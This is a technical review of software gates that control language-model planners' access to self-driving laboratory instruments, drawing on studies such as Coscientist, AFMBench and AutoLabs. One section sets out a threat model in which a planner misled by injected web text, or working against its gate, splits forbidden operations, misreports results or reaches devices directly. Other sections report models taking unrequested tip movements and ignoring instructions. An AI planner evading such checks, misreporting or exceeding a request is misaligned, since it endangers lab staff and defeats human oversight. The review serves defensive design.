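# Gating language-model planners' access to laboratory instruments through validated protocols

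## How a plan becomes an instrument command

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines run them and the results guide the next choice. Ordinary laboratory automation lacks this feedback and repeats a fixed routine. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system, in 1990. For a long time afterwards, logic programs and statistical optimisers chose the experiments. Since 2023, researchers have also used large language models, which can read a paper, propose a reaction and request that instruments run it.

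The planner is the language model, together with its tools, that decides which experiment or step to request next. A gate is software outside the planner that accepts or refuses each request before it can reach an instrument. It is unclear whether such gates prevent unsafe commands, and why a workflow that passes in simulation (a run against software models of the instruments) can still fail on the bench.

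*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots work through the night, moving powders in small crucibles through centrifuges, ovens and X-ray scanners. When a rack jams, the line halts. A graduate student gets an email and a Slack alert, logs in from bed and looks through the laboratory's cameras to see what went wrong.

### One request, from goal to moving hardware

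Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a reaction, run in small vials, gives the most product. The laboratory already has results at 40 °C and 50 °C. The planner uses the chemist's goal, those two results and any literature it has searched to choose the next step, which is to run the reaction at 60 °C for half an hour and then take a small sample for analysis. It cannot tell whether vial A3 is empty or its cap is loose unless it receives camera images or sensor readings.

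A paragraph of text can't turn on a heater, so the planner issues a tool call, a structured request to other software with a named function and arguments:

`heat_and_sample(vial="A3", temperature_C=60, hold_min=30, sample_uL=50)`

The structure makes checking practical. The service that receives a typed call can authenticate the caller, validate the arguments and record the request, as Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*. In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed format. Each call names a role (say, "heater"), an operation (set, execute or read) and parameters with units. It also includes rules for timeouts and retries, and a key that lets the software recognise duplicates. The design has an early control implementation, but they have not yet validated it systematically on hardware.

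The gate belongs at this point in the path. It has the request, a set of rules and some report of the devices' current state. It compares 60 °C with the parameter bounds, the permitted range of each setting in a procedure or on a device. It may also check the function against an allow-list, which names the only methods or commands the gate will permit. If the heater's status doesn't arrive and the gate can't decide, a gate that fails closed refuses the request. The gate doesn't assess the chemistry unless someone adds a check for it. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*. In their system, a language-model planner attached to an analytical instrument in Toronto, the checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether the proposed experiment is hazardous.

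An accepted call starts a protocol, the ordered list of steps that carries out the experiment. In a gated laboratory, these steps come from protocol modules, which are reusable steps with declared inputs, limits, preconditions and expected outcomes that the laboratory has tested before use. The module for this request might start the stirrer, heat the vial, wait for the temperature to settle, hold that temperature for thirty minutes, draw 50 microlitres and rinse the needle. It fixes the order of operations and the conditions between them, but doesn't include which of the laboratory's four heaters is free.

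The orchestrator is the software that schedules steps across instruments and tracks samples and device states. It has other names in the literature, such as "coordinator" in *From Platform to Knowledge Graph*. For example, it assigns a heater, books the sampling arm for half an hour later and records where sample A3 has gone. Its record of the laboratory consists of the commands it has issued and the reports that devices have sent back. If a colleague swaps two vials by hand, the record is wrong from then on, and every later step relies on it.

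The driver is the software below the orchestrator that turns a standard command into signals for one instrument. The request is now only a setpoint, a target value for one device, in this case 60.0 °C on channel 2. The driver has no record of the goal, the sample or the solvent. It would send the same signal whether the vial held water or diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C. Some instruments don't accept external signals. Sisson reports that in the A-Lab's early days, the team had to rig a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

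Two more protections can act once the instrument starts carrying out the command. A runtime monitor is software that watches measurements while a step runs and corrects or stops it. It needs sensors, and *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* calls platforms that operate without them dangerous. An interlock is a device-level mechanism that prevents or stops a dangerous state regardless of what the controlling software commands. For example, a cut-out breaks a heater's circuit above a fixed temperature.

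Measurements return along the same path, and each translation along it loses information. The driver never receives the purpose of the experiment, and the planner receives a number or a completion message, not a view of the vial. No single layer therefore has enough information to decide whether a command is safe. A range check near the driver can reject a command for 600 °C but will miss the ether. A check near the planner could in principle detect the ether, if the record of A3's contents is correct.

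### Why laboratories had already split procedures from control

Procedures were separated from instrument control before language models entered the laboratory, mainly so that chemists wouldn't have to rewrite code for every machine. Steiner, Wolf and colleagues (2019) built the Chemputer, a robot that carries out the usual operations of a synthesis laboratory, and used it to make three pharmaceutical compounds, as reported in *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system*. But someone had to translate each published synthesis by hand into the Chemputer's specialised low-level instructions, which worked on no other robot. Mehr, Craven and colleagues (2020), from the same group, describe that translation as laborious and error-prone in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution*.

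XDL is a chemical description language that represents a synthesis as a sequence of steps, such as "add", "separate" and "evaporate", acting on abstract vessels. The 2020 version had 44 such top-level steps. Mehr and colleagues give the example of a sentence from a procedure in which a chemist adds 125 mL of acetic acid with stirring and heats the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours. A rule-based text reader turns the sentence into an "add" step and a "heat" step, neither of which specifies a pump or a valve. The software then works out that the steps require a reactor, a stirrer, a supply of acetic acid and a heater whose range includes 87 °C. It compares these requirements with a graph of how the flasks, valves, pumps and reactors on the real platform are connected. If a module is missing or doesn't meet the specification, the software reports it. If everything fits, a compiler breaks the steps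 down into operations that the robot can execute. The compiler also adds steps that aren't in the written procedure, such as rinsing the shared tubing between liquids with a solvent chosen by rules of chemical compatibility.

This comes close to a gate, because a procedure that a person can read is automatically compared with a description of the hardware before anything moves. Mehr and colleagues also didn't trust the text reader. They write that natural language is so flexible that some translations will always lose information, so their editor shows each step as an English sentence for the chemist to correct. With this system they made 12 compounds from published procedures, including the anaesthetic lidocaine in 53% yield, and ran a further synthesis on a second robot with an entirely different instruction set.

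The comparison has two limits, which also affect everything built on it since. It checks whether the heater can reach 87 °C, but not whether this mixture should be at that temperature. It also does not check that the graph matches the physical set-up, which Mehr and colleagues leave to the chemist. If the bottle on the acetic acid port holds something else, the procedure compiles without an error and the robot pumps the wrong liquid.

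*Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* (Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues, 2024) later raised the level of the language again by adding blueprints, which resemble functions in programming. Each blueprint is a general procedure with named reagents and parameters that the user fills in. The same chain of blueprints, given different inputs, produced three catalysts in runs of 34 to 38 hours. The acid that worked for the first catalyst gave side-products or decomposition with the other two, and replacing it meant changing only one parameter. But the group later found that the new acid also benefited from a different clean-up, and gave it its own blueprint. This matters if a planner is to fill in the parameters, because one that looks independent of the steps around it may not be.

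XDL standardised the procedure, while SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation) standardises communication with laboratory instruments. Such a standard is needed because, as *Entity-aware pathology workflow informatics* recounts, laboratories mix vendors, software packages and protocols that have no common command language. Under SiLA 2, an instrument exposes a set of "features", each with commands to execute and properties to read, and each value has a declared data type. *Implementing a digital infrastructure for the lab using a central laboratory server* gives the example of a magnetic stirrer with a heating feature, a stirring feature and a mandatory standard feature. Any client that connects can use the standard feature to get documentation of everything the stirrer offers, then start issuing commands.

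Few instruments had this interface built in when that paper appeared, so laboratories write translators, which this report calls drivers. *Control of parallelized bioreactors I* describes one for a block of 48 small stirred bioreactors that communicate over an old serial connection. The translator has functions to start and stop the stirring and set its speed and power, and it sends readings from the built-in sensors to a scheduler. A typed interface like this helps a gate considerably because it rejects malformed commands and values of the wrong type. It doesn't carry the context needed to detect when a well-formed command is wrong. SiLA 2's default encryption protects messages in transit but doesn't check whether they should have been sent.

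*ChemOS* (Roch, Häse and colleagues, 2020) brought the planner into the same modular scheme. Its orchestrator has a central workflow manager and six surrounding modules, three of which (learning, robotics and measurement) are enough to close the loop. The learning module proposes abstract conditions without needing information about the hardware, and the robotics module maps them to settings on a particular machine. Programmers have to write that mapping by hand for each new platform because the interfaces differ.

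In one demonstration, ChemOS had to mix a target green from five dyed solutions without any information about their colours. It succeeded within 25 experiments, using a recipe of 43.6% green, 30.0% blue, 19.6% yellow and 6.8% orange that a person would probably not have thought of. The optimiser was easy to contain because it could output only a set of proportions. It could not specify a different solvent, a hotter plate or a device that the programmers hadn't connected, so its narrow output prevented many of the requests that a gate now has to block.

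### Coscientist

A language model is not so narrowly limited, and Coscientist, the most relevant early demonstration, made full use of that freedom. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) presented the system, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its planner had four commands. Three searched the web, ran Python calculations and searched device documentation. The fourth, EXPERIMENT, ran generated code on the hardware or handed a procedure to a person.

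The main test was to carry out two well-known carbon–carbon coupling reactions, the Suzuki and the Sonogashira, on a commercial liquid-handling robot. Boiko and colleagues made it harder by having the planner use a heater-shaker attachment released after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have learned its commands in training. Coscientist looked up the reactions online, chose reagents, calculated volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program used an incorrect method name for the heater-shaker, so Coscientist searched the documentation, corrected the code and ran it successfully. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. People moved the plates between devices by hand but took no part in the decisions.

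Unlike the XDL approach, this one had no hardware-independent procedure that a chemist could read through and a compiler could compare with the platform. One model chose the chemistry and wrote both the procedure and the device commands in a single program, and the robot's own software turned the Python calls into movements. As the episode with the method name shows, this arrangement exposes commands that don't exist, because they can't run. But if the model writes 90 °C instead of the intended 60 °C in a valid command, the command runs without any error for the model to repair. The designers ran the Python calculations in an isolated container to protect the user's computer from unexpected actions, but the article describes no similar enclosure for code sent to the robot.

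Coscientist kept more of the older separation when it worked through a remote commercial laboratory, the Emerald Cloud Lab. It used the company's experiment language to request a liquid chromatography run, and the company's software filled in the column, solvents and gradient. The request was valid and the run went ahead, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, a fault that no one could have found by inspecting the code.

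Most designs since then have restored a layer between the planner and the instrument. In *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026), language models write XDL, which a parser, a second model and a hardware-constrained simulation then check. In the Toronto system of Liu and colleagues, the planner's proposals never become instrument commands directly; laboratory services validate them and carry them out. Other work instead makes instruments easier to reach. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, which Zhu and Cai describe as a driver layer through which AI agents could discover and operate many kinds of programmable device. Such a layer makes access easier, but who may have that access must be decided separately.

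### What a gate assumes about its planner

How strong the gate has to be depends on what its builders assume about the planner. They may assume that it makes mistakes, that text it reads can mislead it, or that it works against the gate. Published designs don't always specify this assumption, and a check that is sufficient under one assumption can be nearly useless under another.

Error is the mildest and best-documented case. During the Toronto campaign, the planner made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. Three were identical repeats of an earlier call, and three requested samples already in the queue. Each refusal came with an error message, and the planner changed its approach. The rate means little because it comes from one campaign with one instrument, but the pattern is what one would hope for. To catch such errors, a gate needs to check types, ranges,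 duplicates and device state, and to explain each refusal. Where the checks run hardly matters, because the planner isn't trying to avoid them.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a web page or document, and a planner that reads it treats it as part of its task. Zhu and Cai note that this can redirect whatever interface the model operates. In Coscientist, text from the open web went into the same planner that could call EXPERIMENT, and about half of the time the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. A misled planner's requests are hard for the gate to catch because they may be well formed and within every permitted range while serving someone else's purpose. For example, the planner might request a permitted temperature of 60 °C for A3 when A3 is the wrong vial.

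Range checks won't catch that. The gate needs an independent statement of what the laboratory wants done, called the campaign limits. These set out the objective, methods, samples and budget, and a person approves them once for a series of experiments. The planner must not be able to change the limits or supply the approval itself, and the gate should ignore its explanation of why a request is urgent or already authorised.

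A planner working against the gate might split a forbidden operation into permitted steps, misreport a result to justify the next request, or bypass the gate and contact the device directly. Any client that connects to a SiLA 2 instrument can read descriptions of its commands, so a gate on one network route gives little protection if the planner can reach the instrument by another. A gate for this case has to run where the planner can't modify it, hold credentials that the planner never sees, and check sequences of requests as well as single ones. The instrument also needs interlocks that don't depend on any of this software. Even helpful error messages become a liability, because the planner can use them to learn where the limits are.

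Nine of the 12 Toronto refusals took place in the agent's own process on the laboratory server, and the other three in the service on the instrument's computer. That division is reasonable for catching mistakes. But if a planner working against the gate could tamper with its own process, only the checks on the instrument's computer could still block it.

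## The mistakes a language-model planner makes in a laboratory

A false statement from a language model is undesirable, but a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger someone, as King points out. Which commands a gate has to stop depends on how planners go wrong in practice. Take the earlier request to heat vial A3 to 60 °C for half an hour and then draw 50 microlitres. It could go wrong in at least seven ways:

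- The command is malformed, because the planner calls a function that doesn't exist or leaves out an argument.
- A value is out of range, such as 600 °C.
- The unit or amount is wrong, but the instrument accepts it. The planner enters 5 microlitres where the analysis needs 50.
- A step is missing or out of order. The needle draws the sample before the heating, or the stirrer never starts.
- The sample or vessel is wrong, for example A4 in place of A3.
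- The planner adds an action that nobody requested, such as heating a second vial.
- Every step is well formed and matches the plan, but the experiment is hazardous, for example because A3 contains diethyl ether.

Software can recognise the errors at the top of this list from the command alone. For those further down, it also needs the state of the bench, the original request or chemical knowledge.

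### Failed commands and unrequested actions

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it on a flexible arm, the cantilever. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA (Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant), a system that connects language models to such a microscope. AILA's planner passes each request to one of two agents, one that operates the microscope and one that analyses images. The operating agent searches the instrument's documentation and writes a Python script, and a tool then runs that script directly, as *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) notes. The model in Coscientist also wrote the device commands itself.

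Mandal and colleagues wrote AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for a model to carry out on a physical atomic force microscope. Of these, 56 are basic and 44 advanced, and 69 need more than one tool. They tested 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o did best, with a success rate of 65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo managed about half that. Combining skills was much harder than using one. GPT-4o succeeded in 88.3% of the tasks that needed only the documentation, but in 23.3% of those that also needed image analysis.

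Each model made 300 attempts, three at each task, and the group sorted the failures by cause. GPT-4o failed in 29% of its attempts. Its code didn't work in 21.7% of all its attempts, it departed from the instructions in 5.7%, and it chose the wrong agent or tool in the remaining failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 51.6%, mostly because it assigned work to the wrong one of the two agents. Llama failed in 60.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 66.6%.

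Code that doesn't work is the easiest of these problems for a gate to handle, because the failure is visible at once. AILA returns the error message to the model and allows up to 20 corrections. On an instrument, though, failed attempts can have physical effects. A script that crashes at its tenth line has usually carried out the first nine, and those may have moved the tip. A gate can avoid this by validating the whole request before any of it runs.

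The departures from instructions are more worrying. When asked only to change the cantilever, GPT-4o also made potentially risky movements of the tip. It also took extra actions when asked to capture an image and calculate the friction. Mandal and colleagues saw the same behaviour in other models. They call it "sleepwalking" and suggest that the model may be acting from memory instead of following the instructions. Their evidence is limited to a few described cases and a count. They classify sleepwalking as a departure from instructions, so it accounts for at most 17 of GPT-4o's 300 attempts, and sometimes the final result was still correct.

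Sleepwalking is hard for a gate to catch because the extra code works. AILA also lets the planner use general operations, including tip control, and withholds only the documentation for sensitive procedures such as laser alignment. An allow-list that divided operations the same way would have let the tip move. The movement was wrong only because the request didn't call for it, and a check that receives the command without the request can't detect that.

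Knowledge of the field didn't predict which model would operate the microscope best. Claude had consistently led earlier question-and-answer tests in materials science, but it fell well behind GPT-4o on the microscope. The group suspected their own software was the cause, so they connected Claude through a different framework, but the results were consistent with the earlier ones.

These percentages are probably too high for a planner built in 2026, because much stronger models have appeared since. They are more useful for identifying the kinds of error planners make than for predicting how often each will occur. Even if a newer planner scores better on benchmark tasks, that success may not carry over to unseen ones, as the title of a later study, *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), suggests.

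### Wrong amounts and missing steps

The clearest evidence on which errors a stronger model removes comes from *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026). The team built a planner of the same name at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States for a commercial liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. A user describes an experiment in ordinary English, language-model agents turn the description into steps, and conventional code translates the steps into the robot's file format.

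The study compared 20 configurations and ran each one ten times. Some used a single agent and others a supervisor with five specialised agents. They ran on GPT-4o, on o3-mini (an OpenAI model trained to reason through intermediate steps), or on a mixture of the two. The configurations also differed in whether they had calculation tools and whether they checked their own work. The five benchmark experiments ranged from preparing eight calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol to running a timed series of reactions across two plates of vials. An expert's versions of these experiments took 6 to 21 steps. Whenever a configuration asked for clarification, it received an automatic reply to use its best judgement.

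Two scores measure different kinds of error. The F1 score measures whether the plan contains the right steps. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated steps that belong in the expert's version) and recall (the share of the expert's steps that the planner generated). The nRMSE measures whether each vial ends up with the right contents. It is the root-mean-square difference between the planned and correct amounts, over every chemical in every vial, divided by the range of the correct amounts. An nRMSE of 0.25 means the typical error is a quarter of the gap between the smallest and largest correct amounts.

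Reasoning made the amounts much more accurate. In the fourth experiment, a two-plate synthesis, a single agent's nRMSE fell from 0.25 with GPT-4o to 0.10 with the reasoning model. Across the complex experiments, multi-agent systems with full reasoning had 83% less error than those without it. The difference in F1 was much smaller, so a weaker model can often list the right steps but put the wrong numbers in them.

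In the second experiment, the user wants ethylene carbonate added "as a solution of 1% ethylene carbonate in propylene carbonate". The models without reasoning treated this diluted stock as pure ethylene carbonate. For a vial of 500 microlitres that should contain 1%, they would add 5 microlitres of stock instead of 500, a hundredth of the intended amount. Both volumes are ordinary for a liquid handler, so a range check would probably accept either.

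Calculation tools didn't always help, because the planner still had to supply the inputs. In the third experiment, agents needed the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution. They called the right tool but passed it "ammonia" without the percentage, so it returned the wrong concentration. Checking the call against a schema, its declared format, would not have caught the error, because "ammonia" is text that names a real chemical.

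The agents often left out steps that the user hadn't mentioned. Their procedures omitted cooling the plate to 25 °C after heating about half the time when the description didn't mention it, but almost never when it did. Agents that had to guess a mixing speed usually included the mixing step but often chose a different speed from the expert's. Panapitiya and colleagues attribute part of the problem to their own prompts, which lacked details such as suitable shaker speeds.

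A stronger model did not fix every mistake. When all its agents used the reasoning model, the planner often split one addition of water into several, despite explicit instructions not to in its prompt and self-checks. Its chemical additions matched the expert's 74% of the time, compared with 87% when only one agent used the reasoning model. The extra water steps were inefficient but did not harm the chemistry. This is another case of a planner departing from instructions while producing a working procedure, and in this comparison the model that was better at arithmetic did so more often.

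All five experiments ran in the robot's simulation mode, in which the arms don't move. Only the first two, the simplest, also ran on the physical robot. The scores for the difficult syntheses are therefore for written procedures, and they don't show what else would have gone wrong on the bench.

### Why a planner's check of its own plan isn't independent

AutoLabs checks its plans before showing them to the user. In the guided version of this check, the software asks a language model a fixed series of questions about mistakes the designers had often seen. The questions cover units, waiting times, plate layout, solvents, transfers between plates, the format of additions and unnecessary steps. In the unguided version, one prompt asks a reasoning model to look for any mistake, and it can revise the plan up to five times.

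Guided checks mainly improved the steps, by reducing omissions and faulty sequences. Unguided checks mainly improved the amounts, cutting the nRMSE by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than half for every other type of agent. They also made the list of steps worse, again by adding water in several portions. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning model behind the unguided checks probably explains much of the gain. When o3-mini reviews a GPT-4o plan, a more capable model is checking it, which isn't quite the same as GPT-4o checking its own work.

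Both are worth having, but neither is a gate. Suppose a planner makes a serious error in 10% of its plans. If the checker misses one in ten of those errors, regardless of why the planner made them, 1% of plans go ahead with a serious error. If the checker misreads the same sentences as the planner in the same way, it misses nearly all of the errors and the figure stays close to 10%.

AutoLabs's checker can easily repeat a mistake, because the unguided check receives the same system prompt and the whole conversation that produced the plan. The team wrote the instrument's constraints into that prompt in ordinary language, and states that this doesn't guarantee compliance. Panapitiya told R&D World that the check can repeat until the system is "confident" that no errors remain, so the model decides when to stop. He also said that models lose track of their instructions as a conversation grows,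 which is one reason for giving each specialised agent its own. The calculation tools aren't fully separate from language models either, because several of them get a chemical's density from one.

An independent check needs a different method and information that the planner didn't supply. Ordinary code can add up the volumes going into a vial and compare the total with the vial's capacity, and its answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the plan is. Panapitiya and colleagues took this approach for the robot's instruction file because a language model might still make mistakes in the file after several revisions.

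AutoLabs also requires a person to verify the steps before they run. In one part of the study, a systems engineer with deep knowledge of Big Kahuna worked through all five experiments with the planner and improved the results considerably. The engineer still missed several errors, including absent stirring commands in the third experiment and stirring and capping settings on the wrong plate in the fourth. The resulting procedures all loaded into the instrument's software. A person concentrating on the chemistry easily overlooks such dull details, but a rule such as "a heated reaction must have a stirring rate" would catch the absent stirring commands every time.

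### Whether answers about hazards predict behaviour

A planner can get every step right and still run a dangerous experiment. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, compare this to code that is syntactically correct but misbehaves when it runs. A synthesis can follow the correct procedure and still release a toxic gas that an experienced chemist would have expected. Their perspective article doesn't estimate how often this happens. Several benchmarks instead measure whether models recognise hazards.

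*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduced LabSafety Bench, which has 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks based on 404 laboratory scenarios. None of the 19 models tested exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards, although the proprietary ones did well on structured questions. The journal version appeared in January 2026, but the models are probably older than that suggests, because the preprint was last updated in June 2025, according to *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study.

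In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) used a robot's cameras to record 164 tasks at a real workbench, fume hood and sink, and wrote 1,439 questions about them. They gave more than 30 models a multiple-choice test and a second test in which the model had to identify the unsafe factors itself, explain the danger and write a plan, which could be to stop or refuse. Models scored an average of 32.0 percentage points lower on the second test than on the first. Stricter marking could account for some of the drop, but trained people's scores fell only from 92.0 to 87.3.

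Multiple-choice results also hid differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 73.2%, but on the second test Claude 4 Sonnet scored 51.2 and GPT-4o 41.7. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7, but it underestimated the danger 32.9% of the time in scenarios where the right response was to stop or refuse. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of any model in the main results, at 22.9%, while people underestimated the danger in 5.5% of cases. Attention maps suggest that the models underestimate danger partly because they concentrate on opaque, high-contrast objects and neglect transparent glassware.

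Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how workable and safe each plan was. It gave its own plans an average score of 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them matched the expert's plan, compared with 85.4% of people's plans. A plan can differ from the expert's and still be safe, but these results are further reason not to let a planner approve its own work.

In LABSHIELD, the models only describe what they would do, whereas *Labference* (2026) has a simulated robot act and scores its choice separately from its execution. The first task is to bring a balance to a target weight. If the display reads 170 g and the target is 180 g, the robot should add the 10 g weight from a set of 10, 20, 50 and 100 g. Two robot-control models, trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, chose the correct weight in 20% and 18% of 50 attempts each. Random choice would give 25%. In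 the 180 g example, one model moved the 100 g weight and the other the 50 g weight, and both placed it on the balance successfully.

A GPT-driven controller, which is closer to the planners discussed here, chose correctly in all ten of its trials and completed eight. The two failures came from weights that slipped or fell. Ten trials of one easy task under different conditions are too few for a firm comparison. The controller also needed about 30 minutes of computation for about 50 seconds of movement. The simulated physics pauses while the model computes, whereas a reaction on a real bench would continue.

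*Labference* also describes a task that tests whether a planner notices when a result differs from its plan. The planner must put two tubes of equal mass into opposite slots of a twelve-slot centrifuge. Suppose it plans to use slots 1 and 7, but the first tube ends up in slot 2. The second tube should then go into slot 8, and a planner that keeps to its original plan will unbalance the centrifuge by putting it in slot 7. Results for this task are still to come.

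So far, a model's answers about hazards are a poor guide to how it will behave with instruments, though the evidence is indirect because none of these studies gave the same models a hazard test and then control of real equipment. LABSHIELD shows that multiple-choice scores overstate performance even on a harder written test, and AFMBench shows that knowledge of materials science didn't carry over to operating a microscope. A low hazard score is a good reason to keep a planner away from dangerous work, but a high score doesn't justify removing any part of the gate.

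### Which layer could catch each error

Zhang and colleagues propose splitting a gate's work into checks on format and resources before a command is sent and monitoring of timing while it runs. The table divides the work more finely. A state check compares the request with the current record of samples and devices. In a hazard review, someone or something other than the planner assesses the chemistry. Each entry assumes that the layer works as designed.

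| Error | Example | Layer that could catch it | What the layer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | A function name that doesn't exist | Schema | The whole request before any part of it runs |
| Value out of range | 600 °C for a small vial | Bounds, with an interlock as backup | Limits that suit the vial and its contents as well as the heater |
| Wrong unit | Millilitres in place of microlitres | Schema if every value must carry a unit, otherwise bounds | A range narrow enough to expose a thousandfold error |
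| Wrong amount within the range | A 1% stock treated as pure | Simulation, otherwise none | A calculation of each vial's contents and a target that the planner didn't supply |
| Missing step or wrong order | No stirring during heating | State check or simulation, then runtime monitor | Declared preconditions, and a sensor for the missing effect |
| Wrong sample or vessel | A4 in place of A3 | State check, otherwise none | A record that matches the bench and identifies the intended sample |
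| Plan based on an outdated state | Second centrifuge tube placed opposite the wrong slot | State check or runtime monitor, with an imbalance interlock as backup | A new measurement after each step |
| Action nobody requested | Tip movement during a cantilever change | State check in some cases, otherwise none | A comparison with what a person actually approved |
| Hazardous experiment made of well-formed steps | Diethyl ether heated to 60 °C | Hazard review, while a runtime monitor or interlock may limit the harm | The true contents of the vessel and knowledge of how they react |

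## Choosing how much of the instrument the planner can reach

A laboratory can prevent some of these errors before any check runs by giving the planner no way to express them. ChemOS limited its optimiser this way, and builders can also restrict a language model to filling in a form. However, such limits often keep the planner from expressing new ideas as well.

The table shows the same experiment, heating vial A3 to 60 °C for half an hour and then sampling it, at each level of access from narrowest to widest.

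| Access | What the planner sends | What it has no way to request |
|---|---|---|
| A design for a fixed workflow | A form that gives a temperature for each vial | Another order of steps, or another instrument |
| Protocol modules | `heat_and_sample(vial="A3", temperature_C=60, hold_min=30, sample_uL=50)` | A slower heating rate, unless the module has a setting for it |
| Actions within campaign limits | The same call, then whichever permitted call the result suggests | A method, sample or extra budget that nobody approved |
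| Code that software checks first | A program that heats A3, reads a sensor and decides when to sample | A function outside the permitted set |
| Direct device settings | "Write 60 °C to heater 2", then "read heater 2" | Only what the device's interface or its enforced limits exclude |

### A form for a fixed workflow

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave a strong model very narrow access. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 searched for cheaper recipes for cell-free protein synthesis, in which a bacterial extract makes a protein from a DNA template without living cells. A recipe can include dozens of reagents, such as salts, sugars and amino acids, so there are many possible combinations to search.

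GPT-5 produced a file describing one plastic plate with 384 small wells, with four wells for each of 78 recipes and the rest for standards and controls. Ginkgo's software turned the file into runs of existing protocols on its automated laboratory in Boston, so GPT-5 never sent commands to an instrument directly. Ginkgo's staff had written all of those protocols and decided not to let GPT-5 write any, because they wanted it to explore recipes instead of debugging robot instructions.

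Each file first had to pass a schema built with Pydantic, a Python library for validating data. The schema checked the plate's layout, its reserved columns and the number and position of its controls. It also checked the number of replicates for each recipe, and that each reagent was available in the laboratory and its volume was allowed. Buffer, DNA template and extract took up nine of each reaction's 20 microlitres, so GPT-5 could decide only what went into the remaining 11. GPT-5 generated twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed the checks.

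The laboratory ran 480 of these plates over six rounds, and the team later found fundamental flaws in two. In one, GPT-5's design assigned other reagents to the 2 microlitres set aside for the buffer, which took the wells over 20 microlitres. The team then tightened the schema. In a later design, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Each well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose, and made no protein.

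Smith and colleagues cite the two plates as evidence that hallucinations were rare, partly thanks to the schema. But every plate in that count had already passed validation, so the count covers only errors that the schema missed and somebody later noticed, not all of GPT-5's mistakes. The buffer error also points to a flaw in the form, since the planner shouldn't be able to set a quantity that must never change. Still, the error wasted only two plates, and the form gave GPT-5 no way to leave out the incubation or run the steps in the wrong order.

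The same form kept GPT-5 from acting on some of its observations. It wrote in its notebook entries that the variation between identical wells in the first round was a problem, but Ginkgo's staff had to fix it by reformulating stock solutions. It proposed more than 20 reagents that weren't on its list, and people had to find and buy them before it could use them. It also couldn't change the vessel, although the cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in 2-millilitre tubes and only 0.29 in the 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid in the plate. A planner that can design only for one type of plate will optimise for that plate, so people chose recipes to retest in other vessels.

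The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving AI all the credit, because people also improved the extract and the DNA template. Ginkgo Bioworks acknowledged that the preprint had not been peer reviewed when it was released.

From the fourth round, the team also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and a copy of the schema, but didn't expand its access to the instruments. Builders can therefore decide separately how much a planner may read and how much it may do with the instruments. A misleading web page could still have led GPT-5 to write a bad recipe, but it couldn't have made GPT-5 move a robot arm.

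### Protocol modules as a menu

With protocol modules, the planner also chooses which steps to run and in what order, while the contents of each step stay fixed. It can call `heat_and_sample` on A3 and then on A4, but it can't omit stirring or rinsing the needle, because neither appears in the call. But somebody has to test each module across its full range of permitted settings, because the planner may choose any combination of them.

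Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, credit Strickland and colleagues with formalising the rule behind this approach as schema-gated orchestration. Nothing runs unless it validates against a specification that software can check. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) applies similar checks to instruments using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets language models find and call tools. Each tool's schema sets the names, types, units, defaults and permitted ranges of its arguments, and the server rejects unknown fields. For example, to select part of an image, the planner must give four coordinates in the right order, all inside the image. The paper calls this "bounded execution" and explicitly not safety, and such checks would still not detect the ether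 in A3.

Adamidis and colleagues tested a related idea, deterministic tool mediation, on data analysis. A language model chooses a tool and its parameters, and the tool follows one researcher's exact procedure, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result. One of their tools analyses photoluminescence, the light a material emits after absorbing light. To build it, they asked the researcher 30 questions over two sessions. Seven of her answers contradicted their first version. For instance, they had assumed the wrong peak shape and a stricter quality threshold than she used.

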